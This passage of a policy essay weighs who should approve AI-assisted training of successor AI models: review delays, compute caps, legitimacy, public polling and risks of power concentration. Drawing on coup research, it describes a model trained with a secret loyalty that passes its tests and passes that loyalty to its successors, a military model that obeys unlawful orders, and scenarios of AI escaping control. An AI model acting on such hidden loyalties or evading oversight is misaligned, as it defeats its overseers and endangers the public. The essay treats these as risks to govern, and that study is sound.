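These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day wait would cover every incremental improvement, since Amodei would apply it only to significantly stronger models, and a developer could try to advance in steps too small to trigger it. He thinks the figure for the pre-training delay is slightly too low.

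Gould and Bostock separately ran the same takeoff model, and both found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Because they used the same model, their results don't confirm each other. They conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is hopelessly small. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of runaway self-improvement, the waits would total 84 days.

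### A 90-day review in a slow cycle and a fast one

The delays are modest because staff continue their research while they wait. They use the best model they're allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the one awaiting approval.

In the imagined cycle of Models A, B and C, suppose that work on C starts the day B is finished, and that research goes 1.5 times as fast with B as with A. A 90-day review could freeze all work on C, which would add three months to each generation. Or it could keep only B away from the research. Staff would then spend those three months working with A and get through what would have taken two months with B, so they would lose one month. In general, a wait of length *τ* costs

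*τ*(1 − 1/*k*)

where *k* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The table applies this to a developer that would take 12 months per generation without a review, and to one that would take 3.

| Review | 12-month generation becomes | 3-month generation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All work on C stops for 90 days | 15 months | 6 months |
| Only B's use in research waits 90 days | 13 months | 4 months |

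If each generation takes a year, the research-only wait cuts the pace by about 8%, which a company would hardly notice among its other delays. If each takes three months, the same wait cuts the pace by 25%, and a complete freeze halves it. If C needed only two months of work with B, staff using A would finish it just as B's wait ended, and B would contribute nothing to C. A fixed wait therefore slows development by a larger percentage as AI speeds up, without any change to the rule, which is useful for limiting the pace.

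The result depends heavily on *k*, and the value of 1.5 is invented. If B were only 10% faster than A, a 90-day wait would mean losing about eight days. The example also leaves out how small delays compound when each model is a little worse because the one before it was late.

Short generations also give reviewers less time. In the fast cycle with the research-only wait, a report on B that took sixteen weeks, as METR's report on Anthropic's July models did, would come out about a week before C was finished.

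### Where the delay falls

Anthropic is delaying its pre-training run by six weeks, three times as long as its 14-day wait, but on Lifland's figures the six-week delay achieves far less. This is partly because the company would repeat the 14-day wait for each new model. But even if the effects of separate delays simply added up, it would take five to seven six-week delays, or 30 to 42 weeks of postponed training, to match the two weeks gained from the repeated wait.

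Most of the difference comes from when the decision is made. Refusing to let B's training start at month 3 leaves staff and A's agents free to keep finding better methods, and OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that most of the idle chips would go to other research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang", which could produce a sudden burst of progress once somebody approves the run. Thieves could also steal the improvements in the meantime. Keeping B out of research at month 8, by contrast, slows the search for better methods.

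AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid catch-up follows a limit on training only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can return to where it would otherwise have been. An approver could therefore reduce the danger by relaxing a limit in stages. annawang would avoid the problem by letting training continue during the wait. If developers had to pause training while each saved copy waited, they would have a reason to submit fewer copies for testing.

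Anthropic's six-week delay was meant to do more than slow capabilities. The company says it moved staff into security and monitoring, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. These repairs could have made the delay worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous AI by only three days.

An economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also casts doubt on the value of delay. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers these figures by at most about one more percentage point under the best rule Gan tested. The percentages depend on the model's settings, especially how much loss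 of customer service a regulator will tolerate. Still, they suggest that the amount of safety work matters at least as much as the length of the delay.

### Judging safety cases or capping computing power

Under safety-case review, the approver has to judge a new argument for each model. A cap on computing power limits the share of a company's chips that can go into making AI more capable. Someone has to set that limit once, and after that the approver mostly checks records.

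Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the delay Lifland expects from a 90-day wait, but Dean and Larsen think even a year would probably not be enough. Perhaps every two weeks, companies would publish a breakdown of their computing, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the breakdown. In one illustrative breakdown, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. About 32 of the 45 freed percentage points go to customers and only about 7 to non-capability research, which includes safety. If Gan is right about the value of early safety work, a cap should come with a rule about how companies use the freed chips.

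*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports capping in principle. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, because finding better methods requires computing power for experiments. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. If AI researchers could find big improvements with few experiments, a cap would slow progress much less.

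In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that caps on computing alone would be enough. His data concern individual innovations, so they are stronger evidence against a limit on the size of each experiment than against a limit on a company's total computing. Leicht objects that limits on inputs, though easy to measure, are also fairly easy to game.

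The best argument for safety cases is that they limit risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a limit such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient, since that would lower its measured risk. It could also move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues call a well-run version of this system ideal. However, 1% a month seems high, because a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%.

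They also say it would take more preparation than their other options and would hold up less well under an incompetent or malicious government. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would continue with official approval. Westover adds that the review looks only at the model, so it would miss a company with such poor security that spies could steal its methods. He also recognises that reviewers could hold companies back for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

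His stopgaps need almost no judgement about any particular model. One would bar AI models made in the last six months from doing AI research. Another would cut computing for AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

Workload is another reason to prefer a cap or a long wait to safety cases. If generations shortened from twelve months to three, a regulator judging safety cases would have four times as many to read and less time for each, while an auditor checking a cap would still have one report every two weeks. For the next year or two, a small agency seems better off enforcing a cap or a long wait, then moving to safety cases as assessors learn how to judge them.

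A regulator could also combine a cap on AI R&D compute with a deployment lag. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would prefer this if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag matters more in the long term. If they had to choose, they would lean slightly towards the cap. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disagrees and would rather block internal use of risky models.

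Either way, auditors would need to account for all of a company's chips. Otherwise, Lifland warns, a developer could run a model still in its waiting period on computers the auditors didn't know about, or use a rival's publicly released model to do the same research.

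## Who is entitled to decide

An approver could be expert, independent and quick and still have no right to make this decision for other people. That right is called legitimacy, and it's different from being likely to decide well. A stranger who correctly guesses that you need an operation still has no right to perform it. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines a state as acting legitimately if the process behind its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them, not merely if it has the power to enforce them.

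The more harm a training run could do to people outside the company, the more legitimacy its approver needs. Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that policies need stronger justification when they seriously interfere with people's lives, liberty or property. A developer hardly has to justify a run to anyone else if failure would cost only its own money, but the approver needs a very strong justification for its authority to decide if failure could kill people with no connection to the company.

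### Consent, results and procedure

Consent is the simplest answer. Estlund notes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our agreement, not from the doctor's expertise. Anthropic's shareholders agreed to its unusual structure when they bought the stock, but most people Model B might harm have agreed to nothing. Arguing that people accept the risk by using AI products wouldn't help. John Locke similarly argued that people consent to governments by enjoying their benefits, and Estlund replies that people could then consent without knowing it, which defeats the purpose of asking for consent.

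Few people have explicitly consented to their government, so democracies rely on elections. Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, or government by the people, which comes from responding to what voters want, from output legitimacy, or government for the people, which comes from solving common problems and keeping officials from serving themselves. In his view, strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Independent central banks combine the two. Unelected experts set interest rates, but legislators usually define the bank's purpose and can take away its independence. A regulator that approves AI-driven training of successor models could work the same way.

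*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns how voters' demands become policy. It depends on whether the process is efficient and transparent, whether officials answer for their decisions, and whether outside groups can influence them. For a training run, that would mean published criteria, written reasons and a chance for critics to be heard. The Trump administration's secret testing framework does badly by this standard, even though voters elected the president. Good procedure isn't enough, since a company could hold a fair hearing and still be the wrong body to hold it.

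### Does knowing best give you the right to decide?

The usual argument for leaving the decision to experts has two premises:

1. Those who know best decide best.
2. Whoever decides best should decide.

If both are true, the decision should go to the people who understand the training run best, and most of them work for the developer.

The first premise is doubtful because approving a run also involves a value judgement. An engineer might estimate a 10% chance of disaster, but engineering expertise doesn't determine whether that risk is worth taking. Experts may also have the same blind spot. In a debate hosted by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that educated people might share other traits that narrow their moral vision. Frontier AI researchers chose to build these systems, and many own shares in the companies involved, so the same worry reasonably applies to them.

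Estlund mainly objects to the second premise. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If one religion were true, its followers would know best about many things, but that wouldn't entitle them to rule everyone else. Estlund thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, but need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious. Claims to expertise seldom pass this test. Anthropic's leaders may be the best judges of their own models, but the signers of November's statement against the company clearly don't trust them.

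Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, because if fairness were all that counted, a coin flip would do as well as an election. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it's wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. An approver therefore has to be better than chance and acceptable to reasonable people, but it doesn't have to be the best judge available. An AI regulator whose reviewers did no better than a coin flip would fail this test, even if it had been set up democratically.

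In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's acceptability test was close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan's reply is strongest when a majority's mistake would be fatal, but it needs some way to identify who knows best, which is what people disagree about in AI. *Authority and Expertise* makes a similar point without relying on Estlund's test. It argues that experts' authority is justified only if it corrects for other people's unreliability, and that this justification fails if deciding to obey the experts raises much the same problem. Someone who can't tell whether a training run is safe will also struggle to tell which company's experts to believe.

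### Giving a say to everyone affected

An elected regulator answers only to voters in its own country, while a dangerous successor model could harm people anywhere. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) traces its appeal to people's ordinary wish to have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The practical case for treaties rests on stopping harm and slowing a race. The principle adds a moral claim, because it would give a farmer in Kenya a right to be heard about Model B even if American officials judged every training run perfectly.

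Working out who gets a vote is difficult. The philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the people a decision affects depend on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, he includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

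Training a harmless successor model mainly affects the developer, its customers and its competitors, but training one that might escape human control affects about eight billion people. If everyone affected should have a vote, nobody could list the voters without first settling whether the model is dangerous, which is what the vote would be about.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle therefore can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. It also asks why votes should be equal if the right to vote comes from having interests at stake. Some versions of the principle, described in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, give people influence in proportion to their stakes. When the risk is extinction, these versions might give most of the influence to people who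 haven't been born.

The principle is still useful without a world election. A licensing law could require the regulator to give deaths abroad the same weight as deaths at home, and to accept evidence from foreign governments before it rules. Neither change would cost much or require a treaty.

### How the five candidates compare

| Approver | Consent and elections | Results | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
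| Company leaders | Shareholders' consent at most | Great skill, large personal stake | Some published reports, no outside appeal |
| Board or trust | Shareholders, founders or trustees choose directors | Limited by what managers tell them | Mostly private |
| Safety staff | The company appoints them | Great skill, insecure jobs | Mostly private |
| National regulator | Elected legislators create it and can abolish it | Depends on hiring and access | Public reasons and appeals, if the law requires them |
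| International body | Governments consent, not all of them elected | Untested for AI | Depends on the treaty |

The companies' best claim to legitimacy is that they will produce good results. Anthropic's trust is meant to make that claim more credible. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the people the trust is supposed to benefit can't replace them.

Safety staff have no right of their own to decide for the public, but the law could give them one. If a statute required developers to get their head of safety's approval for a training run, the head of safety would hold a power that elected legislators had created and could withdraw.

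International bodies get much of their legitimacy from their members. Scharpf makes this argument about the European Union, whose institutions rest on treaties that national parliaments ratified. He doubts that Europe could legitimately settle its most divisive questions by majority vote, because not every group of people is a political community in which the minority will accept being outvoted. An AI council that approved a risky run over India's objections would have the same problem, and probably a worse one. The draft treaty's two-member council would represent about a fifth of the world's people, and one member, China, doesn't hold competitive national elections.

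### When the experts and the regulator disagree

Suppose a company asks five engineers to review the training of Model B. They own no shares, are completely honest, and judge runs correctly 90% of the time. Elected legislators set up the national regulator properly, but it loses documents and is right only 70% of the time. The panel wants to go ahead with the training, and the regulator refuses.

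Someone who accepts the argument from expertise would let the run start. Someone who cares only about results would probably agree, but would not do so automatically. If 70% of proposed runs are good and the two make unrelated mistakes, there is a 90% chance that this run is good. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the harm from a bad run would be less than nine times the benefit of a good one. The engineers have no special skill at deciding whether that gamble is acceptable. Scharpf's output legitimacy also depends on institutions that restrain self-interest, and nothing guarantees that next year's panel will be as honest.

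If legitimacy comes from elections, the regulator's refusal stands, because voters can change the law or the people who run the agency. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, gives a reason for the company to obey even when the regulator is wrong. Everyone had an equal say in making the law, and breaking it would fail to respect that equality. Estlund would also have the company obey, but because a regulator that is right 70% of the time does better than chance. That reason would not apply to a regulator that was right only half the time.

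A defender of fair procedure would ask how the regulator reached its decision. If the regulator read the engineers' case and answered their arguments, the company should accept the refusal or appeal. If the regulator lost the file, the company deserves a new hearing but still shouldn't start the training run.

The all-affected principle gives the regulator a somewhat better claim than the panel, because the regulator answers to some of the people at risk who don't work for the company. It doesn't fully support either one, because foreigners chose neither.

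If the regulator approves the run but the engineers object, there is little conflict, because a licence allows a company to train a model without ordering it to. The company can follow its panel's advice. A developer needs a special right to impose the risk of training a model, but not to refrain from training one. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to require both approvals, but doing so would block many more good runs. With these invented figures, it would block 37% of them, compared with 10% for the panel alone, while reducing the share of bad runs let through from 10% to 3%.

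### What people say they want

Pollsters have asked Americans who should be in charge of AI, though none of the polls below asked about approving the training of successor models. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a poll for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) has the most recent figures.

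| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 adults, March to April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" first, then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September to October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations first, national regulators second, AI companies fourth |
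| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Navigator Research | National poll, October 2026 | Pick the three you most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international body 21%, none 17% |

The answers depend heavily on the options. The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll, whose reported choices included neither independent experts nor a new agency. Navigator offered both, and AI companies got only 21% even though people could pick three. Bryson Gillette's respondents first read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned significant or extreme risks, which may have made them more cautious. The RAND question is about running AI systems, not approving them.

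In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But they don't necessarily trust politicians instead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A "bipartisan government agency" was much more popular. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harris survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters supported one, though the word "bipartisan" probably helped.

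Support for slowing down AI varies with the wording of the poll question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which support ranged from 55% to 77%. These opinions may not be very firm. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a group founded by the politician Alex Bores. Voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but AI came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about.

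Nearly all of this evidence is American, so it is a weak guide to what most of the affected people want. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). This result shows concern about AI, but not whom respondents would accept as an approver.

### Scientific consensus and public support

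In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Signers also included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon and former national security adviser Susan Rice.

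The two conditions divide the work sensibly, with scientists judging whether the technology can be controlled and the public judging whether to accept the remaining risk. Neither group could go ahead alone. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll wanted superhuman AI delayed until scientists agree it is safe, or never developed. The institute commissioned that poll, but another campaign group, the AI Policy Institute, found a similar majority in June 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable.

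The statement would be hard to use as a rule for successor training. It covers only superintelligence, so a developer could train several successors before anyone agreed that the ban applied. Its terms are also vague. Given how often the researchers in TASTE disagreed, a strict reading of "consensus" might block everything, while a loose one might let a company count its own employees. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a favorable poll, and the statement doesn't specify which country's public must agree. Whoever declared that both conditions had been met would be the real approver.

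## Approval as a source of concentrated power

An office that can declare a training run safe enough can also influence who leads in AI, even if it never refuses anyone. Suppose two equally good developers, X and Y, each produce a new generation of models every three months. The approver keeps each new model out of research until it has reviewed it, and takes one day to review X's models and 90 days to review Y's. If research goes 1.5 times as fast with the newest model, as in the earlier example, each review delays Y by a month. Y then needs four months per generation while X needs three, so X is a whole generation ahead after a year. If generations took twelve months, the same favouritism would take 13 years to open that gap.

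The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for the power of a state that controls a point everyone has to pass through to decide who gets past. In 2012, for example, the payment-messaging network SWIFT cut off Iran's main banks on the European Union's orders, which shut them out of much of world trade. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the idea to President Trump's June order and argues that whoever holds a chokepoint can reward allies, punish enemies and set lasting rules. Approval of successor training would be an unusually strong chokepoint, because only a handful of companies do this training and each would need approval again for every generation.

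### What an approver could do with the power

The crudest way to abuse approval power is to hold back a favored company's rival. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who restricts one company's newest model but allows the release of a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Regulatory capture could produce the same result without corruption. The June order told agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", and Just Security notes that it named no other group. Anthropic already faces suspicion of regulatory capture, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more when Amodei proposed in June that the government be able to block dangerous models.

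An approver that builds or buys AI could also exempt itself. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have reasons for such exemptions, mainly secrecy, but an exemption becomes more valuable as the rule gets stricter for everyone else. In the example of X and Y, a government laboratory that skipped the review would gain a generation a year on every developer that had to wait.

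An official could ask for a favour unrelated to safety in return for approval, such as early access to the model or control over what it will say. Just Security compares the June order's offer to "trusted partners" with the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long "early" access lasts, so in principle a model could remain available only to trusted partners indefinitely.

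Companies may offer favours without being asked. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. This ordinary legal advice shows how quickly businesses adjust to a power with no published criteria.

An office that reviews every training plan in the country might soon know more about building frontier models than any single developer. That knowledge would help it judge plans, but the office could also pass one developer's methods to a favoured company or a government laboratory. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but secrets can move between government offices much more easily. The files would also attract thieves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people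 from a single agency, the Office of Personnel Management.

The remaining power is over timing. In the proposals of Lifland and colleagues, pacing the frontier means moderating "the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", so somebody has to choose that time. A hold could end a week before a rival sells shares, or a month before an election in which the new model would help one side's campaign. An official who knew the date in advance could also trade on it. At Anthropic's first-day valuation, a 1% move in its share price was worth $17.5 billion. The choice also affects other countries. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, which would have weaker models to imitate and fewer methods to steal.

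Delay is probably the hardest of these abuses to prove. A 90-day review looks the same from outside whether the reviewer is careful or hostile, and the reviewer can always point to a real uncertainty about the model.

### If nobody approves

Having no approver wouldn't spread power evenly either. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its models take over most of its research, and its progress becomes four times as fast. By the time the second developer reaches the same point, the leader will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. It can then use its better models to pull further ahead.

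At the extreme, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, offers *AGI and World Government* as work in progress. The note raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, would become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. It also lists less dramatic outcomes, including one in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

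Power could also become concentrated without any dramatic event. In an interview with Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will work at AI speeds. Elections could continue but matter less and less, because a small group with vast AI workforces could bypass the institutions that elections control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that such a group would probably use its AI to entrench itself, so the harm could last a very long time.

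The evidence so far is mixed. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but the Center for American Progress still counts three American companies with a clear lead, and none of them has pulled far ahead of the other two. In Gan's model, a follower gets most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, which would keep leads short. Leads could last longer if a leader stopped releasing its best models, because followers would have less to copy.

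Forethought thinks good countermeasures could make it very unlikely that the leading developer gains a decisive advantage. The developer might have to accept outside oversight of its training, sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Each of these measures requires a body with the power to compel the developer, and that body would be an approver or something very like one.

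The choice depends heavily on how strong the runaway effect turns out to be. If a lead in successor training fades within months, a powerful approver may concentrate power more than the race it regulates. If the lead compounds, the developers are the greater concern.

### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst case, a coup. Anyone trying to overthrow a government has needed the help of people who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse.

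The report describes three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. The model passes its tests, an army or ministry adopts it, and it acts when its hidden master needs it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest models to themselves and use their skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to build up power until they can take over.

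AI-driven successor training makes secret loyalty much more dangerous. If Model A is secretly loyal to someone and does most of the work of training Model B, it could train B to have the same loyalty, and B could do the same to Model C. One person would need to tamper with only one model. An engineer who joined the company a year later could inspect everything people had written and find no sign of the loyalty.

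An approver could be a good defence against hidden loyalties that one model passes to its successor. If model A were going to train model B, the approver could refuse to let the training start until independent testers had searched A for hidden loyalties, and require the same search of B before B worked on model C. The search might fail, because no reliable method exists for finding a well-hidden loyalty, but anyone planning to insert one would have to plan for the search. But an approver is also well placed to take exclusive access for itself, because it can approve a model for its own use and nobody else's.

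Exclusive access can arise without malicious intent. *the coup that arrived early* argues that this is already happening with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving its Mythos model, which is exceptionally good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they can secure their software. The essay accepts that the intentions appear genuine, but a small coalition still controls access to a capability that Davidson and colleagues count as useful for a coup. Constantin reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the partner list now needs government approval.

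The comparison is somewhat strained. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems with several independent parties, which Glasswing partly does, and a bank doesn't gain political power by using Mythos to patch its servers. Their broader scenario is also still a forecast, since nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup and armies still consist mostly of people. But Glasswing does show that restricting a model for good safety reasons can also create a good opportunity for a conspirator.

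### One Western project or several

Some people would address racing between AI companies by merging their frontier projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and private companies. The partnership would get priority access to the most advanced chips and run most of the largest, riskiest training runs. Private developers would join it instead of building their own frontier models, though building their own would remain legal. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but argues that rising costs are already limiting frontier training to very few developers.

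Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. There are three main arguments for a single project. The first is that Western companies would stop racing each other. The second is that pooling their chips might increase the lead over China, and a bigger lead would make it easier to pause when development becomes dangerous. The third is that a single project would have fewer systems to protect from spies and more government help protecting them.

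They find all three weaker than they first look. Regulation could reduce racing between companies, and competition has some benefits, such as companies scrutinising each other's models and publishing safety research to look responsible. China might respond to a merger by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the weights. Politicians who had sold the project as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.

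A major objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Nothing would force the project to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. It would also grow closer to the government, partly because the president's limited attention would not be divided among several projects. A charter could require the project to sell access and answer to auditors, but leaders could reverse those policies more easily than they could escape competition.

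Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project is "probably net bad", but stress that the question is very unclear and that nobody should be confident either way. The answer depends partly on the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. They put the chance that it causes a catastrophe below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher.

Allowing several projects may raise the risk that one of them builds something uncontrollable. If each of four projects had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the combined risk would be about 19%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the projects copy each other's methods and their failures would likely overlap. A single project might also be more careless than any of the four if nobody could compare its work with a rival's.

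Hadshar and Davidson's suggestions for governing several projects include requiring a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. Competitors could still expose each other, and the body could stop a race. It would be a single point of control, but a safer one than a merged project. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had huge amounts of power. A regulator that owns no models would at least have no AI workforce to help it do so.

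### What each approver would gain

| Approver | Power it would gain | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | None over rivals, but a free hand with their own successors | Directors, regulators, staff who speak out |
| Board or trust | A hold over its own chief executive | Whoever elects the directors |
| Safety staff | A strong bargaining position inside one company | Directors |
| National regulator | Influence over every developer in the country, and knowledge of their methods | Courts, legislators, journalists |
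| International body | Influence over developers in every member country | Its strongest members |

Company leaders would gain the least from formal power to approve training, because they already make the decision. Their power could still grow the fastest, since each successful new model strengthens the company relative to those who are supposed to restrain it. A board can limit that growth only if it is independent of the leaders, and several founders hold enough votes to choose the directors. Safety staff could trade their veto for a bigger budget or use it to block a manager they dislike, but they would find it hard to gain power outside the company this way.

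A national regulator could use its position in all the ways described above, but it would also have the most people watching it if the law makes its decisions public. An international body might have the greatest reach and the fewest checks. Under the draft treaty's two-member council, the United States and China could hold every other country's developers below a fixed level for decades, and a company in India or France would have no court to appeal to.

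Wang, writing about companies that use AI agents, warns against "authority without consequence", where the party that decides doesn't bear the results. Every candidate for approving successor training has this problem to some degree. Officials lose little when they block a good model, and company leaders can't pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

### A government that licenses its own military's model

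Suppose a defence ministry wants Model M to do most of the work of training its successor, Model N, which will command the ministry's drones. The country's licensing law covers the ministry as well as private companies, which most governments would not accept. Independent testers find that N is reliable and accurate, and that it obeys any order from the president, including one that a court has forbidden.

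The regulator refuses to license N. The president dismisses the head of the agency and appoints someone friendlier, who approves N the following week. Because the file is secret, no journalist sees the test result and no court reviews the reversal. Every step may have been legal. The licence has made things worse in one way, since the president can tell the legislature that N passed an independent review.

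The applicant in this case doesn't see excessive obedience as a defect, so a ministry that would want to fix a drone that crashed might not want to fix one that was too obedient. The June essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework gives the example of a fully automated drone army carrying out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

Nuclear history suggests that this distinction matters. The US Navy approves its own reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it has run them since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its own crews live next to the reactors, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. The Department of Energy and its predecessors also supervised their own nuclear weapons plants, but much of the harm from those plants fell on neighbours and later taxpayers. In 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado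 over environmental crimes, and the clean-up lasted until 2005. Self-approval worked better where the approver would suffer from a mistake, and a president wouldn't suffer from N's obedience.

Giving the head of the regulator a fixed term would help, although the US Supreme Court has cut back that kind of protection since 2020. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* compares vetting the executive branch's AI systems to confirming its senior officials. Companies already write documents describing the character they want their models to have. Lawmakers can't easily turn "good character" into a legal standard, but they do judge the character of individual nominees. For N, a committee could read the tests in secret, and the whole chamber could then vote in public.

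This would have caught N only if enough legislators were willing to defy the president. Through 2025, the US Senate had voted down only nine cabinet nominees, most recently in 1989, although others withdrew when they expected to lose. Davidson and colleagues also propose that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, a safeguard that would work even if the approver failed. A conspirator would then need hidden or open loyalty from all of them.

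### Dividing the decision

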